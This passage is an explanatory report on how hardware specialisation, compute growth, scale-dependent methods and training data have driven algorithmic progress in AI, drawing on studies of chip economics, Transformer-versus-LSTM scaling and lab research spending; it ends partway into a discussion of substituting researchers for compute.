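The other response to slow processors was to build chips that do fewer things. A general processor has to run unpredictable programs, so its designers use much of the chip's area for cache. A GPU (graphics processing unit), originally a chip for drawing images, is less flexible. In a comparison by Thompson and Spanuth, an Nvidia P100 GPU runs at about a third of the clock speed of an Intel server processor but does 3,584 calculations at once, compared with 28 for the Intel chip.

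The obstacle is the fixed cost. Designing a special chip and preparing to manufacture it cost about $80 million with the newest technology in 2018, or $30 million with an older one, and its buyers have to cover that between them. Meanwhile general chips keep improving and may overtake it. Thompson and Spanuth ask when a buyer does better with one special chip than with a series of general chips bought for the same money. At the break-even point:

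S = ((1 + g)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + g))

S is how many times faster the special chip is than today's general chip, and g is the yearly improvement of general chips. T is the number of years a buyer could use general chips for the price of one special chip, buying a new general chip every four years. The right-hand side is the average speed of those general chips over the T years, relative to the speed of the first.

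T falls as the number of chips sold, N, rises, because the fixed cost is spread over more chips. Thompson and Spanuth assume a fixed cost of $30 million, a production cost of $50 for either kind of chip, and another $50 of fixed costs per general chip. This gives T = 2 × (1 + 600,000/N).

If general chips improve 48% a year, the equation for a special chip that is ten times faster holds at T = 9.2 years, so the special chip can cost at most 2.3 times as much as a general one. Keeping the cost that low means spreading the $30 million over about 167,000 chips. If general chips improve only 8% a year, T rises to 47 years, the special chip can cost nearly 12 times as much, and 27,000 chips are enough.

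| Speed-up from the special chip | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100× | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10× | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2× | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

In 2000–2004, a market of about 83,000 chips could justify a specialised chip only if it was a hundred times faster than a general-purpose processor, but by 2008–2013 being twice as fast was enough.

The exact thresholds are not very reliable, because nobody keeps a chip for 47 years and the 8% comes from the price index for general processors alone. Rewriting software also raises the thresholds, since at $11 a line, a program of 100,000 lines adds about $1 million to the fixed cost. But the direction of the result holds for any speed-up above one, because a specialised chip always has more time to earn back its price when general chips improve more slowly.

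### Google's first TPU

In 2013 Google estimated that the neural networks behind voice search needed so much computing that three minutes of use per user per day would force it to double its data-centre capacity. It decided to build a chip just for neural networks, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Experts put the fixed cost in the tens of millions of dollars.

Google said the chip was 15 to 30 times faster than the processors and GPUs of its day, according to a reader's comment on AI Impacts' *Recent Trend in the Cost of Computing* (2017). Thompson and Spanuth cite another Google claim, that the gain equalled seven years of Moore's law, the long-run trend for chips to double their transistors about every two years. Seven years of that trend is roughly an 11-fold gain. Thompson and Spanuth use tenfold as a realistic speed-up in their model.

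The TPU fits the model, but it is weak evidence that slower progress in general processors caused the turn to specialised chips. Google built it because it expected demand to jump. Deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) increased both the number of chips a buyer like Google needed and the speed-up a specialised chip could offer. Either change would have favoured specialisation even if general chips had kept improving at 48% a year. The first TPU only ran trained networks, using 8-bit numbers, so it made serving cheaper but did not give researchers a new way to train experimental models.

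### Where a thousandfold gain came from

Nvidia's chips show how designers increased speed once smaller transistors no longer provided most of the gain. Dally compares successive Nvidia chips, whose peak speed at running neural networks rose from 3.94 trillion operations a second in 2012 to 4,000 trillion about ten years later, and splits the gain into four factors. The last column here gives each factor's share of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

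| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16× | 40% |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5× | 37% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% |

Smaller number formats store each value in 8 bits instead of 32, so arithmetic uses far less energy. On one manufacturing process, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication uses 3.7 picojoules and an 8-bit integer multiplication uses 0.2. Larger instructions also save energy, because fetching and decoding an instruction uses about 30 picojoules regardless of how much arithmetic it does. That overhead is twenty times the energy of a single 16-bit multiply-and-add, but only about a sixth of the energy of the arithmetic when one instruction multiplies whole blocks of numbers. Chips can also exploit sparsity by skipping zeros, which can double their speed if at least two of every four values in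 a network are zero.

Only a 2.5-fold gain came from better manufacturing, which earlier designers had mainly relied on. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an Nvidia article on the talk, Merritt contrasts the new ideas each chip now needs with a time when engineers counted on shrinking transistors. This is good evidence that engineers redirected their effort.

Some of that effort was algorithmic. A chip's 8-bit arithmetic helps AI only if networks still work with 8-bit numbers, so researchers had to find ways to make them do so. They also had to learn how to set half of a network's values to zero and keep it working well. Number formats and sparsity together give a factor of 32, about half of the thousandfold gain on a logarithmic scale. Most accounts credit the whole gain to hardware, so if scarcity did speed up work on methods here, the usual measures of algorithmic progress would miss part of the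 effect.

The headline number overstates the gain, however. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that such comparisons nearly double the apparent rate of progress by mixing number formats. Holding the format at 16 bits, they find that performance doubled every 1.43 years, a pace that would give a gain of about 130-fold over ten years.

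Some of these gains can't be repeated. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, from November 2026, reports that developers had used up most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025, with common formats already down to 8 or 4 bits. Later slides on the National Academies website extend Dally's count to a 5,000-fold gain in 12 years. Of the extra factor of five, a factor of two came from moving to 4-bit numbers and another factor of two from doubling the silicon area, which also raises the cost of making the chip.

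### Slow price-performance, fast spending

Grace (2017) reported that the price of computing had been falling tenfold about every four years, but now seemed to take about twelve years to fall that far. That would be a drop in yearly price-performance gains from 78% to 21%. Theoretical GPU speeds from Wikipedia implied a tenfold fall in price every 10 to 16 years, and a public collection of benchmark results implied one every 12 years. AI Impacts warned that the data were full of errors and that the older trends used somewhat different measures. It found no further slowing between 2011 and 2017.

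Improvement in price-performance slowed for general calculations, but much less for buyers who could use new number formats and instructions. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated that a tenfold fall in price took 17 years for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 10 years for 16-bit arithmetic. For 16-bit multiply-and-add operations, which neural networks use constantly, it took only 5 years, close to the old pace.

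Other data show faster improvement even without that distinction. Epoch AI found that GPU price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning, compared with the 3.7 years that AI Impacts had taken from the benchmark collection.

The 49% yearly growth since 2023 is faster still, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Smaller number formats can't explain this, because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in its format, so a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long scores the same. The series has other limits. It uses theoretical peak speeds, stops before the chip shortage of 2026, and prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. On that basis, a recent TPU gives about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, but part of the gap is Nvidia's profit margin.

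From 2012 to 2020, as in later years, AI training compute grew more because of higher spending than because of cheaper chips. If price-performance doubled every 2.07 years, it contributed only about a 15-fold gain to the 600,000-fold growth in training compute. The remaining factor of about 40,000, or about 80% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, must have come mostly from larger budgets, which paid for more chips and longer training runs.

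Budgets could rise so much because they started low. A university team could afford the graphics chips for the 2012 model, and by 2020 large companies were paying for the biggest runs. Researchers at those companies had more computing power every year, even as general-purpose processors improved more slowly. Like 2023 and early 2024, the period is therefore a poor test of how a shortage of compute for experiments affects algorithmic progress.

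### The hardware lottery

As chips become more specialised, they may also hold back algorithmic progress by making it harder to test ideas that don't suit them. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, made this argument in a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

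Neural networks are the main example. Researchers had the basic ideas decades before they could use them well. Thompson and Spanuth recount that interest faded in the 1990s because even modest networks were too much for the computers of the time. Graphics chips (GPUs) were developed for video games, but their design happened to suit neural networks. A team used them to train a network for the 2012 ImageNet contest, and it made errors on 16.4% of the images, compared with 25.8% for the best entry a year earlier.

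A rival method is now at a disadvantage if it runs poorly on GPUs. Suppose a new method needs half as many calculations as the standard one, but they are irregular and run on a GPU at a twentieth of the speed. It will take ten times as long to train, and most labs will drop it. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition that ran poorly on the chips of the day. Solvers have had similar trouble on GPUs.

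Slow growth in memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reach the processor, narrows the choice of methods further. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the bandwidth of Nvidia's chips doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while arithmetic speed grew more than twice as fast. Each generation of chips therefore favours methods that do a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data. Methods that move a lot of data around fall further behind, even though the methods themselves are no worse than before.

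One reply to Hooker is that GPUs favour a broad class of methods. They are fast at multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and many network designs, training rules and ways of preparing data rely mainly on that operation. Researchers can also program GPUs for other work, though with more effort. Faster matrix multiplication probably let researchers test far more ideas within this class than they lost outside it. A method that suits ordinary processors runs no slower because GPUs exist, so researchers can still test it, though it loses ground to methods that GPUs speed up.

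Thompson and Spanuth give a reason to doubt that the last point holds in the long run. When customers switch to specialised chips, the makers of general-purpose chips earn less and invest less, so those chips improve even more slowly and more customers leave. Applications that still run on general-purpose chips end up in what they call the slow lane. Costs were already contributing to this cycle in 2018, when a new factory cost $7 billion and only three of the 25 companies that had made leading-edge chips around 2002 were still keeping up.

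The AI boom has partly counteracted this, because money from AI presumably helps pay for manufacturing advances that general processors can also use. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips and many other kinds as well. Epoch AI describes it as the leader in AI chips and in others, such as those for smartphones.

Nobody can directly measure how much the hardware lottery has slowed progress, because there is no record of how well abandoned methods would have worked on chips designed for them. Hooker's argument is strongest for ideas far from today's neural networks. Most of what people measure as algorithmic progress in AI is improvement to those networks, and specialised chips have probably helped there by making each experiment cheaper.

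## From LSTMs to Transformers, 2012 to 2023

Around 2018, language models moved from LSTMs, which used GPUs poorly, to transformers, which used them very well. Researchers have since tried to measure how much algorithms improved over the surrounding decade, and they disagree about how much of that improvement depended on increasingly large training runs. In this section, hardware progress means growth in training compute.

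A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory), reads tokens one at a time and keeps a running memory of earlier ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) explains that such a network needs as many consecutive steps as the text has tokens, so the work is hard to spread over many processors. The Transformer, which appeared in 2017, uses an operation called attention to compare tokens directly with one another. During training it can process a whole passage at once, though the work grows with the square of the passage's length.

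Researchers score both designs by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The lowest possible loss is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses test results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 to fit an equation that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the amount of text it was trained on, and its publication date. If a newer model predicts text better than an older one of the same size trained on the same amount of text, the paper attributes the difference to better methods. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

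Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives the figure of 22,000. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation and note that they never saw a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so methods account for 42% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

The equation wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Epoch AI reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that, because of this error, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

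A more important assumption for this question is that each year's improvements are equally useful at every scale. Ho and colleagues also tried versions of the equation in which the benefit of scaling up changes over time, and these fitted almost as well. Their data therefore can't distinguish a steady stream of new ideas from a few ideas that become more valuable as training runs grow. If compute stopped growing, progress could continue in the first case, but in the second the ideas would stop gaining value.

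### Taking a Transformer apart

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, tries to separate these possibilities by experiment. The team first ran ablations, removing one improvement at a time from a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million parameters.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
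| AdamW instead of SGD, two rules for adjusting the parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, two formulas inside each layer | 1.17× |
| A newer schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05× |

The gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from the changes made since 2017 predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but making all of them together in a Transformer gave only a 1.33-fold gain. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old component hurts a modern network more than it hurt the older network it came from.

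They then added estimates from other papers for improvements they could not test: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3-fold for better data, and about 1.6-fold for better ways of cutting text into tokens. The total they could find at small scale came to about 76-fold, roughly 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold figure.

### A gain that grows with compute

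The next experiment looked for the missing gain at larger scales. The team trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. One set of Transformers had modern components, and a "Retro" set had components like those of 2017. For each design they fitted a curve to the best loss L that a given training compute C could buy:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the floor. A larger α means a steeper curve, so that extra compute reduces the loss faster.

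| Design | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

Ten times more compute removes about 14% of the LSTM's avoidable loss and about 19% of either Transformer's. Because the two Transformers improve at nearly the same rate, the changes since 2017 help by about the same factor at every scale. The LSTM improves more slowly, so the Transformers' advantage over it grows with compute.

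To see how, set the losses of the LSTM and the Retro Transformer equal and solve for the ratio of their compute. If the Transformer uses C, the LSTM needs more by a factor of

(39.7 / 74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 0.000077 × C^0.328

| Transformer's training compute | Gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 14× |
| 10^18 FLOP | 63× |
| 10^20 FLOP | 280× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1,300× |

Every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 4.5, without any new invention. Only the first row is near the range of the experiments. The others are extrapolations from the fitted curves.

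Gundlach and colleagues identify one more change of this kind, in how to divide training compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the model. With a hundred times more compute, their rule makes the model 29 times bigger and the training text only 3.5 times longer. In 2022 the DeepMind team that trained the Chinchilla model found that the two should grow about equally, roughly tenfold each in this example.

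The new rule barely matters for small runs. By the paper's formula, it saves a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP and about 7 at 10^23 FLOP.

The team extrapolated all this to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

- from the LSTM to a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule: 352×
- from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's: 3.7×
- everything else, including mixture-of-experts: 2.6×

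The product is about 3,360, allowing for rounding. The first two items make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. (Accounts by Epoch AI and Forethought give totals above 20,000, which come from an earlier version of the paper and larger training runs.)

Gundlach and colleagues compare their total with the 22,000-fold figure and report a remaining gap of 6.5-fold. But the two figures cover different periods. Their total covers 2012 to 2023, and a halving time of eight months would give about 93,000-fold over those eleven years. On that comparison the gap is about 28-fold, so the experiments account for less of the measured progress than the paper suggests.

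### What a freeze would have stopped

If nobody had been able to train a model with more than 10^20 FLOP, the Transformer and the better division of compute budgets would together have stayed about 280 times more efficient than the LSTM, instead of becoming about 1,300 times more efficient by 2023. Progress measured against the LSTM would have slowed sharply, even if researchers had kept having as many good ideas as before.

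This matters for forecasts that multiply growth in compute by progress in methods. Gundlach and colleagues use a trend in which the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 59% a year on the curves above. A freeze would stop both kinds of growth, so a forecast that removed only the growth in compute would overestimate progress.

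At 10^16 FLOP, the paper puts total algorithmic progress over the period at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law implies for ten years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, uses the older figures to estimate that at a fixed 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7. Even that rate comes almost entirely from the single switch to Transformers.

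A limit on the size of training runs would therefore hold back capabilities for longer than the usual estimates imply. Forethought discusses a proposed treaty that would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, which would soon make the cap too loose. If much of that fall came from training runs getting larger, the cap would stay effective for longer.

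The same evidence is a less clear guide to a future freeze. Progress at fixed compute was slow in the past, which is a reason to expect it to be slow later. But Forethought also suggests that each range of compute may make its own set of methods usable, so a freeze at 10^27 FLOP could leave researchers with many more unexplored ideas than a freeze at 10^18 would have. Labs may also have looked for methods that improve with scale because they expected compute to keep growing.

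### Progress against which baseline?

Scale-dependent methods also make the rate of algorithmic progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary modern Transformers doesn't grow, because they are always twice as efficient.

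Both numbers are correct. The 63% reflects how badly an LSTM would do if trained at today's scale, which hardly anyone wants to do. A lab that already uses Transformers gains nothing from that growth beyond the usual benefit of its extra compute.

Whether slower hardware progress slows algorithmic progress can therefore depend on the baseline. In this example, if compute stopped growing, the rate of algorithmic progress would drop from 63% to zero against LSTMs and stay at zero against ordinary Transformers. The Transformer baseline is more useful for judging whether scarcity leads researchers to better methods, because it counts only what they have added since the Transformer.

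### Methods that look bad when small

A shortage of compute could also hide methods whose benefits appear only in large models. Sanderson and colleagues tested this in the scaled-down GPT-2 experiment that Epoch AI's newsletter also reported. They first classified well-known innovations as either compute-independent or compute-dependent, their term for scale-dependent.

Two compute-independent methods, layer normalisation (which rescales numbers inside the network) and rotary position encoding, had estimated gains of about 1.7-fold each, based on published results. The estimates for the compute-dependent methods were larger, at 7 to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts and 20 to 50-fold for the Transformer. The Transformer estimate comes from the original 2017 paper, where the smaller Transformer needed 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to match a translation system that had used 7.7 × 10^19.

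They then trained models of two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. A score below 1 means the method wasted compute.

| Method | Expected type | 50 million | 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Those three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
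| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

FlashAttention reorganises how a GPU moves data, so it saves time without reducing FLOP. It cut training time for the larger model from 484 to 320 minutes. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the others, and multi-query attention saves memory.

Sanderson and colleagues take the last two rows as support for their theory, since both methods hurt the small model but barely hurt the larger one. This evidence is thin because neither method scored above 1 at either size, so the experiment never showed the large-scale benefit. The scores are also hard to reconcile with the final losses, since both methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model. The supposedly independent methods lost about half of their combined gain when the model roughly doubled in size.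 If that continued, they would be worth little in frontier models.

The history of the two big changes is better evidence, but it is mixed. Researchers did not need a huge computer to notice the Transformer's advantage, because it was already about eight times more efficient than the LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest comparisons. The Chinchilla rule was much harder to find. It made almost no difference at 10^20 FLOP, and Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that this is partly why the earlier scaling rule was not corrected until 2022. Finding the mistake also required training many large models.

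A lab could try to get round this by comparing slopes. Gundlach and colleagues trained a range of small LSTMs and Transformers to see which curve was steeper, and found the difference in three days on eight 2017-model GPUs. So a lab with few chips can sometimes identify a scale-dependent method. But Kaplan's team also fitted curves, and they got the slopes wrong partly because their models were too small.

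Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, has similarly objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few labs can afford frontier-scale runs. Henry Josephson, a co-author of Sanderson's, replied in Epoch AI's newsletter that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of leading chips, far more than most researchers had a few years ago. If he is right, a shortage that reached these middle-sized experiments would do more harm than a limit on only the largest runs.

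### How far to trust the curves

The main weakness of the scaling argument is that it extrapolates far beyond its experiments. The LSTM runs stopped at around 10^17 FLOP, and the headline result is for 1.3 × 10^22, about five orders of magnitude higher. Small errors in the slopes grow over that range. When Gundlach and colleagues held the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP and changed the gap between the slopes by 25% either way, the total of 3,360 ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total in every case, so that part of the finding is more robust than any of the numbers.

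The comparison may also understate how well the LSTM can perform. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that a thorough search for better settings might improve the LSTM's curve. But they trained on passages of only 128 tokens, which may have put the Transformer at a disadvantage too, because Transformers tend to do better with longer passages.

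Later, *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with a redesigned LSTM across 672 training runs, from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. At the same compute, the new LSTM had a lower loss throughout that range. The team was not neutral, because one member, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the original LSTM, and the training recipe for both designs came from the team's own earlier work. The Transformers in the study were also of a plain 2023 type, without mixture-of-experts.

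Even so, the result suggests that the old LSTM's shallow slope was a fault of its design. Beck and colleagues changed the design so that it could train on many tokens in parallel, as a Transformer does. Without the Transformer, researchers might have fixed the LSTM instead, so a gain of several hundred-fold over the 2012 LSTM doesn't mean that the field would have been that far behind.

The two main studies also disagree about the Transformer. Ho and colleagues estimate its gain at 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 46, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate 352-fold. Much of the difference comes from the assumptions. Ho and colleagues use an equation that gives every Transformer the same percentage reduction in loss, so the gain hardly changes with scale, going from 6.6-fold at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2-fold at 10^25. This method could not have found a gain like the one in the scaling runs. But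 the scaling runs did not test anything near 10^22 FLOP, and no other study has repeated them at larger scale with an old LSTM.

Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts as a fixed 2-fold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. The gain was 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. These estimates are hard to reconcile, but either would increase the share of progress that depends on scale, which would strengthen the argument.

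### The case that most of it was data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, instead attributes the fast measured rates mostly to better training data. He compares Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 with Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3. By his account, their architecture and training methods are practically the same, and Qwen3 is far more capable because of its training text. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of artificial text about mathematics, code and general knowledge, much of it resembling the questions in standard tests.

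Millidge says he is arguing mostly from experience, and he proposed settling the matter by training old and new model recipes on old and new data with the same compute. A year later, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a representative public recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP.

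| Improvement, 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both, measured together | about 15× | 1.57× |

The combined gain is well below the 44-fold gain that multiplying the separate gains would give, much as in the ablations. The first recipe was GPT-2's, so the comparison starts after the switch to Transformers and doesn't measure the effect of that switch.

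Experiments on small models may also overstate how much large models gain from better data. A small model can't absorb much, so it gains a lot from careful selection, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han raise this possibility themselves, and Forethought mentions a study in which filtering helps less as compute grows. Patel and Han's experiment would also miss changes to the model that help mainly at large scale or make large training runs possible.

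Data and scale-dependence are largely compatible explanations, because the studies measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues measure how well a model predicts a fixed collection of text. Patel and Han measure scores on mostly multiple-choice tests, which training data can target much more directly. Ho and colleagues can't distinguish better data from better use of data. Epoch AI thinks both explanations are important, and notes that capabilities recently improved during a year when training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependence does.

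The price of reaching one fixed level of performance shows a similar pattern. Byrnes points to nanochat, a small open project that can match GPT-2 for $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. His rough guess is that the 600-fold saving consists of 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better learning methods, 2.5-fold better tuning to the chips and 8-fold better data. By that estimate, the gain apart from hardware prices was 100-fold in seven years, for a model that was no more capable. So progress at a fixed, small scale can be fast, at least while other people are working at larger scales and publishing what they learn.

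If data has driven most recent progress, a compute freeze would initially slow progress less than the scaling curves suggest, because researchers can test many data filters on small models. The gains from filtering would eventually run out, since most of the datasets in the Patel and Han study are selections from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much better a selection can get.

Artificial text depends more on hardware, because it often comes from a larger model. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the outputs of a big one. Epoch AI describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT with 3% of the training compute, though BERT had to be trained first. During a hardware freeze, small models could keep catching up with the best existing ones, but the largest models could no longer improve by growing, so the small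 ones would have less and less left to learn from them.

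## How much computing AI labs use to find better methods

If finding better algorithms takes little computing, a shortage of chips would hardly slow algorithmic progress. The Transformer's advantage was clear in small experiments, while finding the Chinchilla rule took large ones, but two methods are too few to show how much computing such discoveries usually need. Better evidence comes from research papers that report how much computing their experiments used, from companies' accounts, and from attempts to estimate how far researchers can make up for missing chips. In this section, hardware progress means growth in the computing power that a lab has for research.

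### What 36 innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations behind two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. The catalogue covers only methods that the developers used. For each method, Barnett estimated the FLOP used for every model trained in the original paper and added up the estimates. He also recorded the peak speed of the hardware, because some methods need many chips for a short time.

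The Transformer was one of the methods that took relatively little computing to develop. Training all the models in the 2017 paper, including those for side experiments, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. The listed method that took the most is multi-token prediction, from April 2024, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead instead of one. Its experiments took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, about 9,600 times as much. A machine with eight Nvidia H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, could repeat the Transformer experiments in about three and a half hours and the multi-token experiments in nearly four years.

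Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of FLOP. Most of these spread a calculation over many chips without changing its result, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. But they still needed the chips, and one of the nine innovations used hardware equal to about 480 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations could have been developed under various compute limits. About half could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100s. He concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

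Sorting Barnett's entries by date makes that conclusion look weaker. The table shows how many would have fitted under three limits on total compute.

| Limit | Up to 2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023–2024 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 7 of 10 | 8 of 12 | 3 of 14 | 18 of 36 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 9 of 10 | 10 of 12 | 5 of 14 | 24 of 36 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 10 of 10 | 11 of 12 | 8 of 14 | 29 of 36 |

Half of the innovations fit under the lowest limit mainly because many of them are old. All three recent ones that fit are ways of spreading training over many chips, and two of them used the equivalent of about 80 and 400 H100s. A lab with few chips would have struggled to develop those too.

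However, the recent entries may not be typical. Five of the 14 are DeepSeek's own, and developers tend to cite their own work, so the list may leave out methods that other developers found using little computing.

The larger uncertainty is whether researchers needed all the computing they used. Among innovations that took more than negligible FLOP, the amount used grew 2.53× a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). The speed of the hardware they used grew 2.14× a year. Barnett compares this with price-performance, which improved by only about 1.3× a year, so most of the growth came from bigger budgets. Researchers may have run larger experiments because the discoveries that needed little computing had already been made, or just because they could afford to. Frontier training runs grew faster, about 5× a year, so the computing used for a typical innovation roughly halved each year as a share of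 the largest runs.

Barnett's figures understate how much computing researchers used, because they leave out unpublished failed experiments, earlier work that a method built on, and later tests at larger scale. They also leave out closed labs such as OpenAI, which run some of the largest experiments. But researchers may have needed less computing than the figures show, since with fewer chips they could have run smaller tests and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

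### What labs spend on research

Company accounts include the cost of failed experiments, which papers omit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, based on press reports of documents shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion as one year's share of research costs spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion of research computing for 2024.

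Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced. The total was roughly $500 million, or about 10% of the $5 billion. The most important of these models was GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s between 90 and 165 days to train, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Taking the highest value in each range gives about $1.2 billion, which is less than a quarter of the $5 billion. So even if the estimate for GPT-4.5 is much too low, final training runs still made up a minority of the spending.

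In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) made the same calculation for two Chinese companies that published their accounts when they went public.

| Company | Period | Research and development computing | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

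Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a smaller share of their computing on exploration, because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's spending fits this expectation, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's share is uncertain, since about 40% of the cost of its final training runs comes from one video model that may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

The other 77 to 90% paid for experiments, but also for artificial training data and for models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending. Research probably accounts for a smaller share of the calculations, because chips sit idle more often during research, when jobs fail or people stop to look at results.

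Newer figures don't separate experiments from final training runs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

Large computing budgets show that labs consider experiments worth paying for, but not how much progress labs would lose by running fewer of them. A rich lab's lowest-priority experiments may contribute very little. The way a lab divides its computing also limits how it could respond to a shortage. If OpenAI had cancelled all its final training runs in 2024, it would have had only about 11% more computing for the rest of its research. To protect experiments from a serious shortage, a lab would have to take chips away from paying customers.

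### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. Here it is the percentage by which labs increase computing per employee when wages rise 1% relative to the price of computing. Computing and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They combined headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, GPU rental prices, and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the years they list for the four companies add up to only 25.

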